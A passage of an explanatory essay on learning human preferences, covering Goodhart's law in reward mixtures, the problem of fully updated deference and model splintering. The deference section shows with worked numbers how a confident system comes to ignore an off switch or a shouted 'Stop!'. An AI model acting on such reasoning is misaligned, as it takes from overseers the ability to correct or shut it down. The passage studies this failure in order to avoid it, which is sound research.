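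"Slightly longer" depends on the programming language, and nobody has defined precisely which languages are reasonable. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's starting probability, even 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. But the proof doesn't show whether the reasonable account or its reverse is shorter, so designers can't count on simplicity to favour the right one.

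The fourth premise is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, apparently more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of what people want would have to include the size of each bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. A reasonable account therefore needs information that can't be found in behaviour alone.

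Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret. For a single choice between two actions, tossing a coin limits the worst-case regret to exactly half the maximum.

One reply is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They propose building a minimal set of these "normative assumptions" into the learner. They also mention a promising first attempt in which the learner starts by assuming that a person is roughly rational and then adjusts the planner to fit the person's systematic mistakes.

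Most preference models already contain a normative assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if annotators pick long answers because they mistake length for quality, the model learns that they want long answers. Such an assumption narrows the set of hypotheses enough to make learning possible, but a wrong one can exclude the correct hypothesis.

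### Whether a mixture survives strong optimisation

Demski's post is about the problem of Goodhart's law in systems that keep several hypotheses and maximise their weighted average. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

1. It is dangerous to optimise a slightly wrong reward function very hard.
2. A weighted average of slightly wrong reward functions is itself a slightly wrong reward function.
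3. So it is also dangerous to optimise the average very hard, unless something about averaging removes the danger.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) states the law as a prediction that overoptimisation begins beyond some critical point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the extent of overoptimisation depends critically on how common very large errors are. Suppose plans have a true quality from 0 to 10, and each plan's score is its quality plus some error. If no error exceeds 1, the highest-scoring plan will be close to the best one. If one plan in 1,000 has an error of 100, a search through 10,000 plans will probably find about ten of these, and the highest-scoring plan will be one of them.

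Averaging can reduce the damage. An error of 100 under one of ten equally weighted hypotheses adds only 10 to the average. Demski grants that a mixture may withstand more optimisation than a single hypothesis, but he sees this as a difference of degree and expects the mixture to fail too.

Even a correct hypothesis in the mixture may not help, because a plan that scores badly under it can still have the highest average score. Suppose ten equally weighted hypotheses score plans from 0 to 100. Ordinary plans score 55 under all ten, because all ten fit people's past judgments. Under each hypothesis, independently, an unusual plan has a 1% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0. A system that examines 1,000 unusual plans will almost certainly choose an ordinary one. If it examines ten billion, it has about an 87% chance of finding one that scores 100 under six hypotheses, for an average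 of 60. The correct hypothesis then has a 40% chance of being one of the four that give the plan 0.

If the weights are accurate, this is a good bet, since a 60% chance of 100 is worth more than a certain 55. Demski accepts that maximising the average is the best strategy when the probabilities are objectively right. But the world is much more complicated than any distribution a system can calculate with, so designers can only hope that theirs is good enough. *AISC team report*, a 2023 post by participants in AI Safety Camp, adds that the best actions usually lie far from the cases for which designers have good data. A system choosing such actions has to rely most on its initial probabilities, which are notoriously hard to choose.

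Demski sees more promise in calibration, where a system corrects estimates that are predictably too high. If plans with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated system lowers those estimates and chooses among the other plans. Calibration needs a record of similar cases, so it offers little protection against extreme plans that the system has rarely encountered.

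A commenter on the post replied that the system would keep asking questions. On this view, the initial set of hypotheses should be broad enough to include the correct one. The system would narrow the set by asking questions until the remaining hypotheses implied the same action or the user couldn't tell them apart. If an unusual situation made them imply different actions again, the system would resume asking. The commenter also doubted that a reasonably intelligent system would have ruled out every hypothesis under which a terrible plan rated poorly.

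Demski answered that the evidence eventually runs out. The remaining hypotheses may differ only in ways that the system can't test, and it can't devote unlimited resources to learning ever finer details of what people want. It would then optimise fully for the remaining mixture. That mixture may still include hypotheses under which the plan is bad, but the others outweigh them. The commenter's best response was to suggest telling the system that people will learn more about their own values later, so that it keeps its actions compatible with many values they might adopt. This is sensible, but it replaces maximising the average with a form of caution, which is the change Demski was arguing for.

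Armstrong had two replies. He defines human preferences as the output of a procedure that starts from observations and a set of normative assumptions, so the correct preferences are in the set by definition. People might still object to what the procedure produces. He also thinks the outvoting argument exaggerates the danger if preferences involve steep losses. In the example with ten hypotheses, suppose the plan scores −1,000 instead of 0 under the four hypotheses that count against it. The average becomes −340, and the system chooses an ordinary plan. This works if the designers know how steep the losses should be.

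### Why a system might stop deferring

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference" concerns a system that lets people correct it because it is unsure what they want.

1. The system's goal is to maximise the reward that people have in mind, which it doesn't know exactly.
2. It accepts correction because the correction is evidence about that reward.
3. As it observes people and asks them questions, it learns everything that they can teach it.
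4. After that, a correction no longer changes its estimate of the reward.

The system then has no reason to accept correction. Even before that, if it expects to learn the reward next month by watching people, it may prefer not to be switched off today so that it can use what it learns.

Suppose a robot has understood its user with probability p. Its plan scores 10 if it has and −50 if it hasn't, and being switched off scores 0. The user always presses the off switch when the plan is bad, and presses it by mistake 5% of the time when the plan is good. Obeying the switch then scores 9.5p on average, and ignoring it scores 60p − 50. At p = 0.9, obeying scores about 8.6 and ignoring scores 4, but ignoring scores more once p exceeds about 0.99.

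A robot can safely ignore a mistaken press if it has learned the correct reward, but this requires the correct reward to be among its hypotheses (realizability). The robot with the drawing became certain of B when its user said to keep the drawing. If the user now shouts "Stop!" as the robot picks it up, the robot can explain the shout under B only as a slip of the tongue, so it carries on to the table and ignores the user's best chance to reveal C.

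Ryan Carey examined this kind of failure in a 2017 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this setting, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on the whole set of hypotheses and their probabilities being right.

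A designer could also reserve some probability for "none of the above" and have the robot treat every order to stop as correct in that case. With a permanent reserve of 2%, p could never exceed 0.98, and the robot in the example would always obey. But if the user pressed the switch by mistake 25% of the time, the robot would start ignoring it at about p = 0.95, so a 2% reserve would be too small. The designer would have to choose a reserve in advance that is large enough for the worst case.

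Armstrong discusses a similar difficulty in his AXRP interview. A system that had people's real values could easily tell when their feedback was reliable, because the feedback would be reliable exactly when it pointed towards those values. He says a system shouldn't reason this way from the beginning. If it had the wrong values, it would use the same test to reject the feedback that could correct it.

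### When there is no fact to find yet

In the drawing example, the user wants something the robot has failed to consider. In other cases, people have no settled view for any hypothesis to match. Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers both. In the interview, he gives the example of the old idea of temperature, which has at least two successors, one in physics and one in the study of how hot or cold people feel. The four elements of the ancient Greeks, another of his examples, have no real successor, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds.

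This problem mostly hasn't arisen for the word "human" because few borderline cases exist. Armstrong points out that the cases people do argue about, such as embryos, cause some of the fiercest disputes over rights. If many Neanderthals were still alive, they might not value some things that human rights protect, and they might value others that those rights don't cover. A powerful AI could create many more such cases. "Human" might then have several reasonable extensions, and further study of present-day people wouldn't show that any one of them was correct.

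Armstrong doesn't think there is a true essence of human values to discover, so he concludes that theory can't show that alignment must succeed or that it must fail. He draws some encouragement from the claim that "all men are created equal", which led fairly directly to votes for women, though its writers hadn't intended this. Legal equality also grew out of many conflicting feelings about fairness, and a society that started again from the same feelings might have ended up with something else.

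He suggests several ways for a system to proceed, but doesn't know which would work. The system could rely heavily on human feedback, or on an idealised version of it. It could extend people's everyday preferences first and then fit them to their views about what their preferences should be, or do these in the opposite order. People could also avoid creating the borderline cases.

Another option is to combine the possible extensions conservatively, for instance by adding their logarithms. Armstrong thinks this is feasible because people usually value each further unit of a good thing less than the last. For example, few people could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most possible answers lead to a world with both art and people.

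Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised an objection. Suppose he has always wanted a high bank balance. One hypothesis is that he always will, and another is that he will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length. Both fit everything he has done so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two are exact opposites, so no compromise is good under both.

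Armstrong replied that a real reversal should leave some trace, such as Filan saying that he planned to cash out or had come to think money was evil. The system should ignore hypotheses in which preferences reverse without one. He also called the conservative combination a placeholder and agreed that it works badly for directly opposed values. His reply gives designers a reasonable way to discard many pointless hypotheses, but it depends on knowing which changes are relevant. Everyone losing consciousness is plainly relevant and the length of a blockchain is not, but Armstrong acknowledges that making this distinction relies on human judgement.

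He is more hopeful about the AI trained on videos of happy people. He believes that once a system has a good model of the world, "real people are happy" will be one of the simplest explanations of the videos after "make videos like these", and far simpler than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, the few simplest hypotheses would include one that is roughly right. He says he believes this strongly but hasn't proved it.

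### Value generalisation

In 2026 Armstrong returned to the problem in a series of posts on "value generalisation", the ability to extend values to new situations as a person would. He argues that values need special treatment because they aren't tested against observations. A system that models the world with a bad concept makes bad predictions and can replace the concept. It might even drop the concept "human" and describe everything as atoms. But if it dropped "human" from its goals, it might predict just as well as before, so its predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

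He says people follow roughly three steps. They notice that a situation is new, work out which features and concepts matter, and weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at weighing concepts but unreliable at the earlier steps. A system that could only notice new situations would still be useful, because it could stop or call a person. If it could also identify what mattered, it could ask a much better question. The cleaning robot, for example, might ask whether its user minds if it moves things.

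His evidence includes a riddle that he gave to Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. In the riddle, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that the creature is small, pale and rather stupid, so it isn't human. The model answered that the creature was human. Its answer even mentioned the similarity to the story of Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped, but not the possibility that the creature in the riddle was also a chicken. This is only one prompt, and many human readers would probably give the same answer because its wording strongly suggests a person.

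A commenter objected that the test was also unfair because onlookers who saw Diogenes would see the bird, while the model had only a few words to go on. A related objection is that systems keep getting better at describing what is in front of them. Armstrong accepts that better descriptions would solve this riddle, but expects each improvement to leave new failures elsewhere. His example is self-driving cars, which he says still need human oversight because they can't handle novel situations consistently. He also admits that both sides can read the same evidence as strong support for their own view.

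Another commenter thought that people exaggerate how much worse language models are than humans at generalising, and suggested household robots as a better test than most benchmarks. The commenter also warned that a system can become more capable in new situations without extending its values correctly. Armstrong agreed and said this was the problem he wanted to solve. He also concedes that his research isn't safe, since a method for extending values would probably make systems more capable in general. He would rather give this ability to weak systems now than to powerful ones later, and he hopes to sell AIs that have it.

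Armstrong's method remains unclear. When a commenter asked whether he planned to train models on records of people reasoning about unfamiliar moral problems, he said that such records would help but weren't the plan, and he declined to share all the details. Another commenter asked how to verify that a system was achieving its moral goals. Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation would let developers test, and partly prove, that a system extended values at least as well as any human would. That test would require a standard for judging extensions in cases no person has faced, and Armstrong himself argues that the world doesn't supply one.
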